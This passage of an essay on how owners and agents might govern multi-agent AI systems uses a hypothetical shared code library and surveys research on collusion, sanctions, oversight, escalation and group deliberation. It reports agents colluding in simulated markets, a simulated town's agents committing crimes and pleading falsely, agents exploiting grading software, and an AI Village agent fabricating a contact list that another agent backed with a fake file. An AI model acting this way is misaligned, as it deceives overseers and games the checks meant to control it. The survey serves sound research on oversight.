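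Letting one agent enact laws alone raised the success rate in the harshest version to only 15%. A treasury of 100 units, which the agents still had to distribute by law, raised it to 27.5%, and ten of the eleven successful communities kept all five members. This supports the case for owners making the rules. If the library's agents are fighting over too little testing time, an owner can buy more machines, which may help more than a better voting rule.

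### Roles and mutual checks

A third party could also design the institution and leave agents to work inside it. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue for this approach, which they call institutional alignment, in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*. Developers now train models mainly through human feedback, which Evans and colleagues compare to a parent correcting a child. They doubt that one-to-one correction can work for billions of agents. Human societies rely on lasting institutions such as courts and markets rather than on everyone being virtuous.

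A courtroom works because the judge, attorneys and jury have defined roles, regardless of who fills them. Evans and colleagues want similar roles for agents, with powers that check one another. For example, a labour department's AI could audit a company's hiring algorithm for bias, and a court's AI could examine an executive-branch AI's risk assessments. People would fill some of the roles, and no single concentration of intelligence, human or artificial, would regulate itself.

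In the library, one agent could propose a change, a second could test it and a person could approve the release, with a rule that nobody fills two roles for the same change. If the proposer works for the games studio, the tester could come from the bank. The essay reports no test of such a design. Separate roles also don't guarantee independent checks, because the proposer and the tester may run on similar models and miss the same attack, just as Kohli's nine judges often made the same errors.

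A simulated market provides better evidence that outside institutions can work. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents run competing firms that repeatedly chose how much of several products to make. The agents could collude by dividing the products between them. The researchers compared three conditions, with 90 runs of each. In the first, the agents had no rules against collusion. In the second, their instructions banned it. In the third, software gathered evidence from market results and applied penalties from a public rulebook, which also listed ways to regain good standing.

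Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs without rules and 5.6% of runs with an enforced rulebook. A written ban made no reliable difference, so a rule that exists only in an agent's instructions may fail whether an owner or an agent wrote it.

Penalties do not always work either. Hyland-Wood and colleagues rebuilt Emergence World with only Grok agents and added sanctions. In one study, a single agent received 54 of the 57 sanctions, and sanctioned agents typically committed their next crime one game hour later. When software blocked criminal actions, there were no crimes in any run. The market agents may have responded to penalties because these cut the profits they were pursuing, whereas the worst offender in the town had a prompt that encouraged its behaviour.

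Where possible, the library's software should block a forbidden action instead of punishing it afterwards. It can block a change that has not passed a vote, but not a misleading argument, because deciding whether a message misleads requires judgement.

### Three settings for owners' rules

How far owners can set the rules depends on who owns the agents. In an August 2026 report for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues describe three settings.

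Under singular governance, one organisation owns every agent. If the bank owns all 100 library agents, it can decide who votes, read every log and shut down any agent. The bank can still govern badly, but nobody disputes its authority.

Under federated governance, several organisations bring their agents into a shared environment and accept common rules. They can write the rules together, or a platform can set them as a condition of entry. Reid and colleagues give the example of a shared open-source codebase, where contributors use their own agents under a common licence and the maintainers review the work. The library fits this description if the bank and the games studio both have agents there. The bank can still instruct its own agents, but it can't inspect or shut down the studio's.

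In an open environment, agents deal with unknown parties on public infrastructure without any central authority. An owner can restrict its agent to a few harmless actions, or voluntarily join shared systems for checking identity and reputation and deal mainly with agents that use them. These systems are immature. *Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) examined the community around OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, for 64 functions that a working society would need. At most 19% were present, and no mechanism coordinated them.

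### What a federated agreement must settle

The agreement first has to cover admission, and should name the owners that may take part and set conditions for their agents, such as passing joint tests with the other owners' agents. Reid and colleagues favour joint testing because agents that are safe alone can still fail together. The library's agreement would also need to limit how many voting agents each owner may register, or the studio could copy its speed agents until they had a two-thirds majority.

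Enforcing these limits requires each running copy of an agent to have its own lasting identifier, linked to an owner that every other participant can verify. If ten copies share one account, nobody can tell which of them removed a safety check.

Monitoring is harder when each owner sees only its own logs. Reid and colleagues recommend a shared log that reveals tampering, in which each owner signs the record of what its agents did. The signature stops the owner from later denying that it made the record, but does not prove that the record is true. Owners should also have to report incidents to one another, since the studio may notice a corrupted file days before the same fault reaches the bank.

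The agreement must specify who runs this shared system. Hyland-Wood and colleagues compared different arrangements using agents from three organisations. An honest central host prevented all crime. When the host favoured its own organisation, it let that organisation's agents commit 71 crimes, upheld none of the 42 complaints against them and upheld all 55 of their false reports about innocent agents. With a record that every organisation checked for itself, the same attempts at cheating led to no crimes or false convictions in ten runs.

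Two of the three researchers designed the technology behind the shared record, and the agents had no tools for attacking it, so the test was favourable. But it also revealed a weakness of self-government, because none of the agents proposed removing members of the cheating organisation, although they could have.

Responsibility for harm should be assigned in advance, because there may be no single culprit afterwards. Suppose a speed agent makes the routine faster, a security agent approves one check per file, and a third agent changes how the library splits files. Each step could be reasonable, yet together they might let an attack through. Reid and colleagues suggest attaching responsibility to roles beforehand. Here, the owner whose agent approved the release might pay for repairs, whichever change caused the fault.

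The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* of September 2026 has similar priorities, including standard identifiers, continuous monitoring and incident reports. It also recommends liability rules, insurance and purchasing standards, which would give owners a financial reason to sign and comply with such an agreement.

### When a decision goes to a person

Escalation needs triggers that the agents cannot easily avoid. A confidence threshold like Kang and Diponegoro's is easy to avoid, because agents can report higher confidence. Facts that software can check make better triggers. The library could escalate any change that breaks existing programs, any vote that ends in deadlock and any release that would be hard to reverse. Reid and colleagues also suggest escalating actions that are new, costly or visible outside the organisation.

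Different questions should go to different people. The studio should decide whether its agents may exceed the permissions it gave them. The agreement could send a dispute between the studio and the bank to a joint panel or an outside arbiter, since an employee of the studio should not settle it. A suspected attack should be reported to someone on duty who can stop the release immediately.

That person needs the power to stop agents as well as advise them. Reid and colleagues describe a case from AI Village, a long-running project in which agents from several companies work together. One agent invented a list of 93 contacts, and another created an empty file with a name that made the list seem real. Four agents then spent four days looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. The search ended when a person intervened.

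An owner's decision must also reach the agent in time. In another of the report's examples, a buyer lowers its purchasing agent's spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation. The agent checked the limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. The library's software should check an agent's authority whenever the agent votes or publishes code, because the owner may have changed the agent's instructions during the debate.

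The most serious difficulty is speed. If each of the 100 agents escalates two decisions a day and a reviewer needs 15 minutes for each, the library needs seven full-time reviewers. With fewer, the queue grows or the reviewers stop reading carefully. Reid and colleagues warn that people who face constant requests start to approve them by reflex, trust the automated system too much and eventually lose the skill to spot mistakes. An owner might then have very little control over the agents, even with a complete record of human approvals.

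They suggest a maximum workload for each reviewer. When the queue exceeds it, the system must slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more people. Automated rules can handle changes that are low-risk and easy to reverse. If only one in ten of the library's requests needs a person, a single reviewer can keep up. Owners can test whether reviewers are still paying attention by adding known errors to the queue and counting how many they catch.

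A new routine could also wait 24 hours after the vote before release, which would give owners time to object. For emergencies, the software needs automatic limits that stop releases when, for example, test failures suddenly rise. People can investigate afterwards.

Someone must also decide what happens while a request waits. In Ghoroghi's design for buildings, software that refuses an agent's command to the heating system must leave the system under a tested fallback, because a building without any control can also become dangerous. In the library, the obvious fallback is to keep the old routine, but delay then favours the 15 compatibility agents, as deadlock does, and gives them a reason to escalate every change. If the old routine has a security hole, waiting is dangerous. The agreement could limit how often a coalition may escalate and set a different fallback for urgent security repairs.

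### Rules that do not bind, or bind the wrong people

Whether software outside the agents enforces a rule seems to matter more than who wrote it, and such software can enforce the agents' rules as easily as their owners'. Critics of self-government say that agents will ignore their own rules when it suits them. The false pleas for credits in the Claude town support this criticism, as does the split among the DeepMind agents over exploiting their grading software. But the written ban that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested also failed, and the agents had not written it.

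Enforcement does not stop agents from making rules that are bad for their owners. The 55 speed agents could vote to shorten every review, and the software would reliably enforce a rule that the bank would never have accepted.

Ghoroghi would make some rules harder to change than others by putting them in a constitution, a set of enforceable rules that bind every agent, whoever built it, and control how the agents make and change the lesser rules. Amending the constitution takes a more demanding procedure than an ordinary vote. A rule belongs in it if the worst harm to absent people from leaving the rule to those present would outweigh the delay and rigidity of fixing it in place. The promise to support old programs would qualify, because most of the people who rely on them have no agent in the library. The length of a debate probably would not, so the agents could adjust it themselves.

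This division also answers the complaint that owners are too remote to write good rules, since owners would write only a few and the agents would write the rest. It does not settle who checks the enforcement software. Ghoroghi accepts that the software can be wrong and that agents or their owners need a way to appeal when it wrongly blocks something.

### Disputes between owners

Owners can each govern their own agents well and still have no authority over what happens between agents with different owners. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, expects that a few platforms will tightly control their own agents and that nobody will be able to resolve disputes between platforms. A bargain binds the owner who authorised an agent to make it. But when thousands of agents bargain, they settle on standard terms that no owner authorised, and those terms limit what everyone can agree to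 next.

In the library, the agents might develop a habit of trading speed improvements for security checks and always leaving out compatibility. Each trade could be within the agents' authority, even though neither the bank nor the studio ever decided to abandon old programs. Inspecting the agents one at a time might not reveal the problem. In an experiment by Baronchelli's research group, a population of agents developed a strong preference for one name even when no agent showed that preference on its own.

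An owner may not notice that it is getting a worse deal. Baronchelli cites an Anthropic trial in which agents bought and sold goods for 69 employees. People with a stronger model got better deals, but those with a weaker one rated their deals about as fair. If the bank uses a better model than the studio, the bank's agents may win more concessions while the studio remains satisfied.

A federated agreement can address part of this objection by naming an arbiter before any dispute begins. Reid and colleagues compare such agreements to aviation, where a flight from Sydney to Singapore passes smoothly between two national regulators because both follow an international framework. Baronchelli would rather divide powers among several institutions, as markets do, than create a single authority over all agents. His proposed test is whether a person harmed by an outcome that many agents produced can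 reach someone with the power to put it right.

Agents that meet in an open environment have no prior agreement and often no arbiter. Even with an agreement, a ruling may take weeks, while the disputed code can spread to thousands of programs in a day. The owners should therefore agree in advance which version stays in use until the arbiter decides. If the licence allows it, an owner that loses can copy the library and maintain its own version. This gives the studio some protection against a hostile majority, but the studio would have to pay for the maintenance alone and would no longer receive the bank's security repairs automatically.

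## Whether groups of agents differ in outlook and learn from one another

An owner that copies the library and leaves has stopped trying to reach agreement with the other coalitions. Staying to argue makes sense only if those coalitions have different knowledge or values, and if agents can learn from what the others tell them. People who favour a written procedure or a mediator assume both. If all 100 agents see the question in much the same way, a debate between them uses more compute than asking one model and adds little. If they differ but don't learn from each other's facts, the debate only delays the vote, as sceptics of discussion would expect. Whether agents can learn from each other also affects who should make the rules, because agents that can't learn from a rival coalition will be poor judges of a rule that harms it.

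### Near-identical choices

Anthropic has examples of agents built on one model making the same choices. Of 30 agents, 18 named their branch of the code "mvp-game-loop". In a simulated writers' workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked another group to build something impressive, over half the agents built either a ray tracer (a program that draws realistic images) or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects hit similar failures, although they could have warned one another.

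Agents that behave alike do more damage when they share a resource. Anthropic had agents manage job queues on a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. They all tried to get ahead by sending automatic requests many times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

The bank's and the studio's agents would probably be less alike than Anthropic's, which typically shared a model and a set of instructions. Anthropic expects more variety among agents in ordinary use, though still less than among people. Copies of an agent can also become less alike as they work. In another Anthropic experiment, 45 agents with identical instructions looked for security flaws in 15 open-source projects and posted on a shared forum. They built their own tools and came to specialise in particular types of flaw.

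### Four kinds of difference

Agents can differ in their model, information, assigned persona or owner's interests. Some of these differences are more useful than others, and some are easier for a protocol to check.

Running each coalition on a different model seems to reduce the sameness of their outlooks only a little, as Kohli's panel of judges suggested. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, while for human forecasters it is typically between 0.1 and 0.3. Better models may not solve this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors.

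Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why mixing models has a limited effect. Suppose two models accept false claims with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ. The probability that both accept the same false claim is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each accept one false claim in ten and their errors are independent, both will accept 1% of false claims. A correlation of 0.36, the average Gorbett and colleagues measured within model families, raises this to 4.2%. The average across families, 0.26, raises it to 3.3%. These measurements used classifiers that read the models' internal activity. In the same data, pairs from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, and pairs from different families 8.9%. With another type of classifier, pairs from different families did slightly worse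 than pairs from the same family. Choosing accurate models may therefore matter more than choosing models from different companies.

Models that make the same errors can still learn from one another. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, and a majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. But on 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. Some of those correct answers must have been lucky guesses, but others may have come with a reason that would have persuaded the other models.

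These tests concern facts. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) also looked at values, using topics from 12 real citizens' assemblies on matters such as climate policy and healthcare. Groups of five agents filled in the same surveys as the human members. The average distance between two participants' answers was 18.8 for people and about 6.5 for agents. Mixing models within a group raised the agents' average to about 9.5, still only half the human figure.

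Assigned personas produce much more variety. When Flechtner gave agents value profiles derived from the human surveys, the distance rose to 27.7, well above the human level. In *More Is Not More*, Yao (2026) tested seven models on 100 open questions and found that a single sentence stating an occupation gave most of the gain in diversity. Adding age, race and location did not reliably increase diversity further.

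*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) found no relation between the diversity of a group's personas and its performance. In Flechtner's test, discussion brought agents closer to agreement on which considerations mattered, but not on which policy to choose. This is odd because the personas specified the considerations but left the policy preferences open. The test was small, with 60 deliberations on three topics.

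Differences in information are more promising, since a new fact can change an agent's mind without changing its priorities, but the facts have to be relevant. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), researchers gave the nine agents in each group different random numbers. With one model, total demand for the main resource barely changed, but the agents' choices within each group became mixed enough for nine of 24 groups to complete all their jobs. Random numbers can stop agents from all making the same choice, but coalitions can't learn anything useful from one another's numbers.

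An owner's interest is the most stubborn difference, because it can survive a complete exchange of facts.

| Difference | What a protocol can require | What it can verify |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A mix of model families among the voters | The model's identity, if the company that runs it signs a statement |
| Information | Publication of evidence before the debate | Whether others can reproduce a result, but not whether an agent withheld one |
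| Assigned persona | A role in each agent's instructions | The wording of the instructions, if the operator discloses them |
| Owner's interest | A named owner and a declared stake | The owner's identity, but hardly its true priorities |

Information is the only one of the four whose content other agents can test for themselves.

### Facts that stay private

Scattered facts are useful only if agents mention them and the others listen. Anthropic tested this with hidden profiles. Groups of four agents chose between two options in scenarios such as hiring or buying property, then voted. Each model went through 400 episodes. Groups running on Mythos 5 picked the better option about 85% of the time, while the other models managed between 17% and 36%. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. (In Prakash's hidden-profile tasks, by contrast, the council and the single agent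 scored almost the same.)

Most of the groups did worse than the 50% expected by chance because they followed the misleading facts they held in common. Mythos 5's result suggests that this weakness may shrink as models improve, although it still fell short of the single agent's.

Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, investigated where such discussions go wrong. Across 15 models and 65 hidden-profile tasks, groups were right 30.1% of the time, while single agents given all the information were right 80.7% of the time. The researchers then changed how the groups communicated on 18 of the tasks.

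| Form of discussion | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarises each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Agents exchange key facts, then decide | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Each agent's first message contains all its facts | 92.6% | 98.2% |

The agents could reason well with one another's facts once they had them, but they agreed too early, before anyone had asked what else the others knew. This is good evidence for a written procedure, and especially for software that enforces it, since merely instructing GPT-4.1 agents to share everything raised accuracy to only 46.7% on three of the tasks.

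However, the test somewhat favored the "exchange, then decide" rule. Under this rule, each agent has to give a reason why the leading option might be wrong, and in a hidden profile the option that leads at the start is always wrong. The library's agents wouldn't know whether they were in such a situation. A compulsory dissenter is risky for the same reason. Telling one agent in four to dissent raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23.3% to 49.2%, but cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%. Li and colleagues also found that talking helped less in larger groups, adding 35 percentage points in groups of three and less than one in groups of seven.

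Software can also decide who speaks next. In Babu, Kaur and colleagues' *Consilience* (2026), a controller tracks how confident the agents are, how much they disagree and whether the last message contained anything new. It can then prompt an agent to challenge the leading answer, explain a disagreement or supply a missing fact. On hidden-profile tasks, the best version averaged 83%, compared with 26% for taking turns in a fixed order. Removing the step that calls on a quiet agent hurt performance the most. The controller also worked when the agents ran on different models. However, it needs far more computation than the transcript shows, because it simulates the result of every possible intervention before choosing one.

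All the agents in these experiments had the goal of finding the right answer. But a library coalition might withhold a test that weakens its case, and an owner might forbid its agents to reveal customer data. A full-disclosure rule would be hard to enforce against either.

Anthropic points out that making agents more trusting would help with hidden profiles but also make them easier to deceive. In another Anthropic experiment, an agent relied on four scouts for information, and one of them sometimes lied. The scouts' reports overlapped, so the agent could have caught the liar by comparing them. Mythos 5 stayed near 85% accuracy as the lies became more frequent, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62%.

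### What discussion adds to the facts

It is natural to compare a group with a single agent that has all the facts, but this mixes the question of how much the group loses because its facts are scattered with the question of whether discussion is useful at all. *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration*, a July 2026 benchmark by Wang, Yang and colleagues, allows a comparison of the two. Its 180 tasks include planning a menu when each agent knows only part of the stock and the guests' tastes, and dividing jobs among three agents with private resources. The table shows scores on the job-division tasks, without calculation tools, as a percentage of the best possible result.

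| Model | Group, scattered facts | Single agent, all facts | Group, all facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 80.3 | 91.7 | 95.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 53.5 | 79.8 | 87.8 |
| GLM-4.7 | 60.1 | 58.5 | 79.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 49.7 | 40.5 | 55.0 |

Every group given all the facts beat the single agent. With GLM-4.7 and GPT-4.1-mini, even the group whose facts were scattered among its members did better than the single agent. Wang and colleagues found in the transcripts that agents caught errors during the exchange, so discussion can help in ways other than bringing out facts. But the single agent had only one round, with its internal reasoning switched off, while the groups had up to six rounds. Some of the groups' advantage may come from having more opportunity to think, which could also help a single agent.

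The menu tasks are less encouraging for coalitions with different priorities. When the guests' preferences were given as numbers, two GPT-5.1 agents scored 95.6, almost the same as a single agent's 96.7. When the preferences were partial descriptions in ordinary language, the pair scored 56.0, compared with 90.7 for the single agent. The library's owners are more likely to describe their priorities in words than in numbers.

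### Camps in larger groups

With 100 agents, group size could also be a problem for the library. In *Flag Game*, Pavlova and Tanaka (2026) showed each agent a small piece of a hidden national flag and let agents exchange guesses in pairs. Accuracy rose with group size up to 16 agents, then fell. Small groups sometimes agreed on the wrong country. Larger groups did so less often, but were more likely to split between the right country and a plausible alternative. In one example with the French flag, 16 agents agreed on France, while 64 split between France and Peru.

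Engelland (2026), in *What a flag game teaches us about building better agent teams*, reports an explanation familiar from human groups: members of a large group mostly talk to those who already agree with them. That can't be the cause here, because the experiment paired speakers and listeners at random. The paper's own model relies on evidence instead. Agents whose piece of the flag seems decisive keep their opinion, and the others copy what they hear. If a fraction a of the pieces points firmly to one country, the chance that none of N agents has such a piece is

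(1 − a)^N

Suppose 20% of the pieces of evidence point to France and 5% point to Peru. In a group of four agents, the chance that nobody has a piece pointing to France is 41%. With 16 agents, that chance falls to 3%, but the chance that nobody has a piece pointing to Peru is still 44%. With 64 agents, the chance for Peru falls to 4%. Both sides then have members who won't change their answer and who keep persuading undecided agents. The model reproduces the fall in accuracy only if it also assumes that undecided agents accept one answer more readily than the other.

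Agents with the same goal can split into camps, much as DeepMind's agents did over a flaw in their grading software. Pavlova and Tanaka consider a split less dangerous than agreement on a falsehood, because some agents still have the right answer.

Teams that mixed GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 did better than teams with only one of them. The two models were about equally accurate alone but made different kinds of mistakes. GPT-4o's wrong guesses usually fitted the piece it had seen, while GPT-5.4 more often misread its piece but was better at combining other agents' reports. When models have complementary skills, mixing them may therefore help more than the error correlations suggest.

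Some agents gave too much weight to other agents' messages. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up the right answer as contrary messages accumulated, even when its piece of the flag ruled out every other country. When all agents could see all the reports, instructions on how to weigh those from other agents raised accuracy from 54% to 81%. Pavlova and Tanaka warn that a toy model cannot support conclusions about deployed agents, so the peak at 16 should not be used as a limit for the library.

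### One agent per user

In the flag game, everyone wants to name the right country. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) instead gave each agent its own user. The users' requests competed but left room for compromise. In 77 scenarios, the study compared these teams with a coordinator, a single agent serving all the users.

In the scenarios closest to the library, four users each want a code fix merged before a release, but there isn't enough testing capacity for all four. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 92% of the value of the best possible plan and the team achieved 81%. The coordinator nearly always merged the most valuable fixes first, while the teams often did not. The team reached 97% when the agents knew the release manager's order of priority and a lead agent cut the last fix. But someone had to supply that order, and the library's coalitions disagree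 about what the order should be.

When researchers' agents shared a computing budget, a team that could exchange messages reached 30% of the best result, compared with 7% for a team that could not and 64% for the coordinator. This is the clearest sign that communication between agents with different users can be worthwhile. The opposite happened in a simulated clinic, where Opus 5 agents booking urgent appointments for different patients succeeded 69.5% of the time with direct messages and 81.0% without them. Agents without direct messages could still read shared patient notes, which may have given them enough information.

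Agents sometimes failed to learn from one another because messages did not reach them in time. In group food orders and travel bookings, one user made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The request was sent to the agent completing the order in at least 94% of cases, but reached that agent's working context in time in only 47% to 67%. Paliskara and colleagues then reran failed Claude episodes with software that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 honoured the request in 73% of these reruns, compared with 46% of reruns without the block. The library could similarly lock an agent's ballot until the software has shown the agent every open objection.

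The coordinator did better, but the bank and the studio may still have reason to keep separate agents, since both would have to trust a shared one with their private information. Better instructions can also close the gap. In the clinic, telling agents to book urgent patients the same day and to act on information from relatives raised the Opus 5 teams' success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%.

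### What happens when people deliberate

People who already agree tend to adopt a more extreme version of their view after discussing it among themselves, an effect psychologists call group polarisation. In 2005, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had about 60 people from two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, discuss climate policy, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions with others from their own city. The liberal groups generally became more liberal and the conservative groups more conservative, and views within each group became more alike (*What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, 2007). If agents behave similarly, the library's 30 security agents could harden their position before they meet the other coalitions.

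Mixed groups with moderators and balanced information often behave differently. In the 12 citizens' assemblies that Flechtner used for comparison, members' answers moved slightly closer together. Their reasons and preferences also became more consistent, as measured by the Deliberative Reason Index. For each pair of members, the index compares ρ(C), the correlation between their views on the considerations, with ρ(P), the correlation between their policy rankings:

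DRI = 1 − 2 × average of |ρ(C) − ρ(P)|

If two members' correlations are 0.5 for considerations and 0.1 for policies, the difference is 0.4 and the pair scores 0.2 on the index. Members can disagree completely about policy and still score 1 if they disagree just as much about the considerations. The index rose by about 0.10 in the human assemblies and by 0.03 in groups of agents with detailed instructions on how to deliberate. On some ethically contested topics, it fell among the agents, although their discussions were about as respectful and well argued as human ones.

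Moderation may matter as much as mixing participants with different views. Kimmo Grönlund, Kaisa Herne and Maija Setälä gave groups in Finland briefing material, discussion rules and trained moderators for a debate on immigration. In *Does Enclave Deliberation Polarize Opinions?* (2015), they report that opponents of immigration became more tolerant even in groups where everyone had started out opposed. A protocol for agents might therefore help within each coalition before the coalitions meet.

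It is uncertain how much of this applies to AI agents. People are commonly thought to polarise because they want the group's approval and because they hear a one-sided set of arguments. One-sided arguments could well affect agents too, but it is unclear whether agents have anything like a desire for approval. Agents also start with much more similar views than people do, so there may be few differences for an assembly's method to reconcile.

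Human and AI groups can fail in similar ways for different reasons. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) reports that on three of the hidden-profile tasks, human groups were right 38.5% of the time after discussion and GPT-4.1 groups 23.3%. It attributes people's failure to share all their information partly to limits on time and effort. An agent could list all its facts in seconds, so a prompt to do so would probably help it more than extra time.

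### An experiment that would settle the question

None of these experiments compares results with and without exchange, using equal resources, for coalitions that differ in both information and interests. Researchers could test this with the library by giving the speed coalition the timing measurements and the security coalition the records of attacks. Each owner would have a fixed payoff, such as a loss for every successful attack or a gain for every second saved. Comparing these runs with others in which the coalitions have the same information, the same payoff or both would show which difference makes exchange useful.

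Each version needs three conditions. In the first, the coalitions never communicate and use their whole token budget for private analysis. In the second, they publish their evidence but do not argue. In the third, they publish their evidence and then deliberate. All three conditions should use the same total number of tokens, including those used by any mediator. Every coalition could add proposals to the ballot, and all agents would then cast hidden votes under the same closing rule.

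The researchers should measure how well the winning code performs, what each owner gains and whether one coalition's facts appear in another's proposals. For comparison, they would also need to run a single agent that has all the facts. The experiment would be expensive, at about 11 billion tokens for four versions of the library under three conditions, with 20 runs of each. This estimate assumes 46 million tokens per run, which is the average per scenario when an Opus 5 team goes through 74 of the *Worse Together* scenarios once, processing about 3.4 billion tokens in total.

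If publishing evidence works as well as deliberating, the library should publish its tests and vote. If deliberation works better than publishing evidence, even when the owners' interests conflict, a mediator or a formal debate would be worth the resources. If neither beats private analysis, the sceptics are right, and the coalitions should use their tokens for their own tests.

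## Who speaks for a group and how its support is counted

The library's 100 agents can't all hold separate conversations with one another, because that would take a channel for every pair, or 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 channels. Each of the three coalitions could instead send three delegates, agents that speak for it before the other coalitions. The nine delegates need only 36 channels among themselves. They also have to consult the agents they speak for, and connecting each of the other 91 agents to its coalition's three delegates adds 273 channels, for a total of 309.

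A shared forum would replace separate channels, but every agent would have to read every message. If each of 100 agents posts one message per round, together they have 9,900 messages to read, compared with 72 for nine delegates.

### How many agents can reach agreement

Large groups may also find it harder to agree. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, tested this with two opinions that had meaningless names, such as "k" and "z", so that agents had no reason to prefer either. Each agent started with one of the two. The software repeatedly picked an agent at random, showed it every other agent's opinion and asked which opinion it wanted to support. Each agent had about ten turns.

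Nine of the ten models roughly followed the same curve:

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

Here P(m) is the probability that an agent chooses the first option, and m is that option's lead as a share of the group. The number β, which the researchers call the majority force, measures how strongly agents follow the majority. If 60 of 100 agents support the first option, m is 0.2. An agent with a β of 0 ignores the others and chooses that option half the time. The probability rises to 60% with a β of 1 and to 77% with a β of 3.

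A group of N agents reached full agreement quickly only if β was above about ½ log N, which is 2.3 for 100 agents. For most models β fell as groups grew, so beyond a critical size full agreement became practically impossible. That size was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested.

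Newer models seem to follow majorities more reliably. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (August 2026) repeated the measurement with six models and found that Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 reliably followed even narrow majorities at every group size. GPT-4o's β still fell as groups grew, but not when the prompt included the number of supporters on each side. The paper concludes that some models misread long lists. That may not be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o had no such trouble when asked only which opinion was more common.

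The paper also reports no size limit for DeepSeek's chat model, but this result requires only a lasting majority, not full agreement. DeepSeek's β stayed near 1.9, which is below De Marzo and colleagues' threshold for any group of more than about 45. According to the formula, 100 such agents would settle with about 97 on one side, enough for any closing rule except unanimity.

Showing agents a running tally is therefore a simple way to help them agree, but it also lets them copy one another, which hidden votes are meant to prevent. These experiments measured conformity, since neither option was better and the agents exchanged no reasons. *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, an AlphaGalileo press release on the published version of De Marzo and colleagues' study, mentions follow-up work in which groups agreed completely on wrong decisions.

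*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason not to trust a large group's agreement. In its simulations, pairs of agents earned points for choosing the same word from two options. Above a certain size, all populations that reached agreement settled on the same word, which was sometimes the one agents had tended to avoid at the start. With one pair of words, this reversal appeared among Llama agents only in groups of six or more.

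Small groups can also fail to agree. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested whether groups of agents could agree on one of their members' starting numbers, with nothing at stake. Groups of four succeeded in 46.6% of runs and groups of 16 in 33.3%, and most failures were timeouts after 50 rounds. The models were small, and the larger of the two succeeded far more often (67% against 16%). Still, even a meeting of nine delegates needs a deadline and a rule for what happens if they don't agree.

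### Choosing and instructing delegates

A protocol has to define what counts as a coalition before anyone can speak for one. Agents could register as members, or the software could group them by owner or by voting record. Polis, an online tool for public consultations, groups people who vote alike. There is no single right way to do this, according to *Opinion Group*, a page from The Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit behind Polis. Registration is easier to check, but it lets agents choose whichever group suits them.

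The next choice is how to select delegates. If the speed coalition fills all three places by majority vote, 28 of its 55 members can choose every delegate. A proportional election could guarantee a place to any 14 members who vote together. Drawing lots is hard to manipulate, but it often misses a small minority. If five of the 55 disagree with the rest, three delegates drawn at random will include any of them only 25% of the time.

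A coalition's official position can hide disagreement among its members, as *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) warns about political parties. In that paper's design, each agent represents one lawmaker and writes a statement based on the lawmaker's votes. A mediator combines the statements into a draft, and the agents point out what it should keep, add or correct. A library coalition could write its position in the same way and record how many members support each part.

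Delegates may have to follow instructions or be free to use their own judgement. Burke defended free judgement in his 1774 speech describing Parliament as a deliberative assembly. Strict instructions would prevent a security delegate from accepting one check per file, however good the evidence, while complete freedom would let the delegate agree to no checks at all. A reasonable compromise is to set limits, such as "at least one check per file", and require the delegate to consult the coalition before going beyond them. Such consultation is slow for people, but 30 agents can reply within seconds.

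Delegates should ask their members about each new question instead of relying on stored descriptions of their views. On Habermolt, the platform where agents represent people, Low and colleagues found that opinions written from an agent's memory of its user were more alike than those written after an interview on the topic. Average similarity was 0.745 for opinions from memory and 0.649 for those from interviews, on a measure where 1 means identical. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same four words. The comparison is rough because only 33 opinions came from interviews.

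Members also need a chance to ratify the result. Letting them correct mistakes afterwards may not be enough, since only 8 of 91 Habermolt users had ever revised an opinion their agent submitted. Agents can check texts more diligently than busy people, but the protocol should still require members to vote. Otherwise, a minority could control the outcome. If each coalition has one vote and instructs its delegates by majority, 16 security agents and 8 compatibility agents could carry a proposal that the other 76 agents oppose. Weighting the votes by coalition size doesn't solve this, because 28 speed agents could then control their coalition's 55 votes.

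### Closing rules compared

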